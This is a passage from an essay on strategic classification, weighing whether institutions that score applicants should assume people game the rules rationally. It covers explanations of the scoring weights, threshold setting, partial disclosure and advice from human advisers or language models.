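If people misperceive the weights, the institution could try to correct their misperceptions. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest research into explanations that reduce such biases. Their chart was already accurate and simple, so a better explanation would probably have to show how each change affects the score, as a calculator can.

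Unqualified people can read the explanation too. If it corrected the bias completely, College B's result would improve from −60 to −40, because the people who had been falling short were mostly qualified, but College A's would drop from +20 to −40. So a college that keeps its rule unchanged should want to correct the bias only if the bias was hurting it.

The college could raise its threshold at the same time. In the example with a threshold of 80, perfect understanding lets the college accept only qualified people. But those who start near 60 spend almost the whole value of admission on getting in, so the better explanation helps the college more than it helps them.

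The objection is weaker when people respond by improving. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can cheat, improve or do nothing. Some cheat even though improving would certainly get them accepted, because cheating takes less effort and might work. An explanation that tells people what to improve is therefore safest when cheating takes a lot of effort or is unlikely to succeed.

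An institution can also release true but incomplete information about its rule, and *Bayesian Strategic Classification* finds that this can serve it better than revealing everything. This result assumes that people combine the information sensibly with what they already believed. In the experiments on hidden rules, however, partial information led some people to see correlations that didn't exist.

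### When the rational model is good enough

The rational model is easy to work with because a short formula predicts what everyone will do from the weights, the costs and the reward. Even Lv and colleagues call it a useful idealisation and a natural baseline, and present their own model as a complement to it. Its simplicity justifies using it to study which features will attract gaming, or how a change in costs will affect gaming, but is a poor reason to set an actual threshold at 80 instead of 60, especially since the noisy model is also fairly easy to analyse.

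A more substantial defence is that the rational model serves as a worst case. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a version of this for a single feature. Among all models in which nobody puts more into gaming than acceptance is worth, and anyone accepted at one threshold would also be accepted at a lower one, the rational model leads to the highest optimal threshold. They treat this result as a criticism of the model, because the model also leads to the highest social burden.

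Whether an institution should plan for the worst case depends on which mistake it fears. Under a fixed rule, rational people get accepted whenever they can do so for less than the reward, so others who won't spend more than the reward can't get in where rational people would fail. The model therefore gives an upper limit on how many unqualified people will be accepted. That limit is valuable in fraud detection, where one false acceptance can be very costly and a wrongly rejected customer can often appeal. But the model gives no such limit on how many qualified people will be rejected. The limit on false acceptances also fails if people spend more than acceptance is worth, or if the institution has underestimated the reward or overestimated the costs.

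People may still learn to respond rationally, which is the remaining defence of the assumption. Such learning is most plausible when they face the same rule many times, see the results and can control their features precisely. The New York teachers who raised exam marks to just over the cutoff met all three conditions. Most college applicants, by contrast, apply only once or twice and never learn how close they were to the admission cutoff.

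Professional advice could replace experience if the adviser knows the rule. Xie and colleagues conclude that language models can give effective advice even without seeing the rule, with overall score gains similar to or higher than those the rational model predicts.

Advice also has to reach every applicant. Suppose the college sets its threshold at 80 because most applicants have good advisers. An applicant who scores 60 on the résumé and 90 on the cover letter has a true score of 66 and is qualified. With an adviser who knows the weights, the applicant reaches 80 at a cost of 288 units. Without an adviser, and believing that the weights are 0.65 and 0.35, the applicant spends 166 units, reaches only 76.3 and is rejected.
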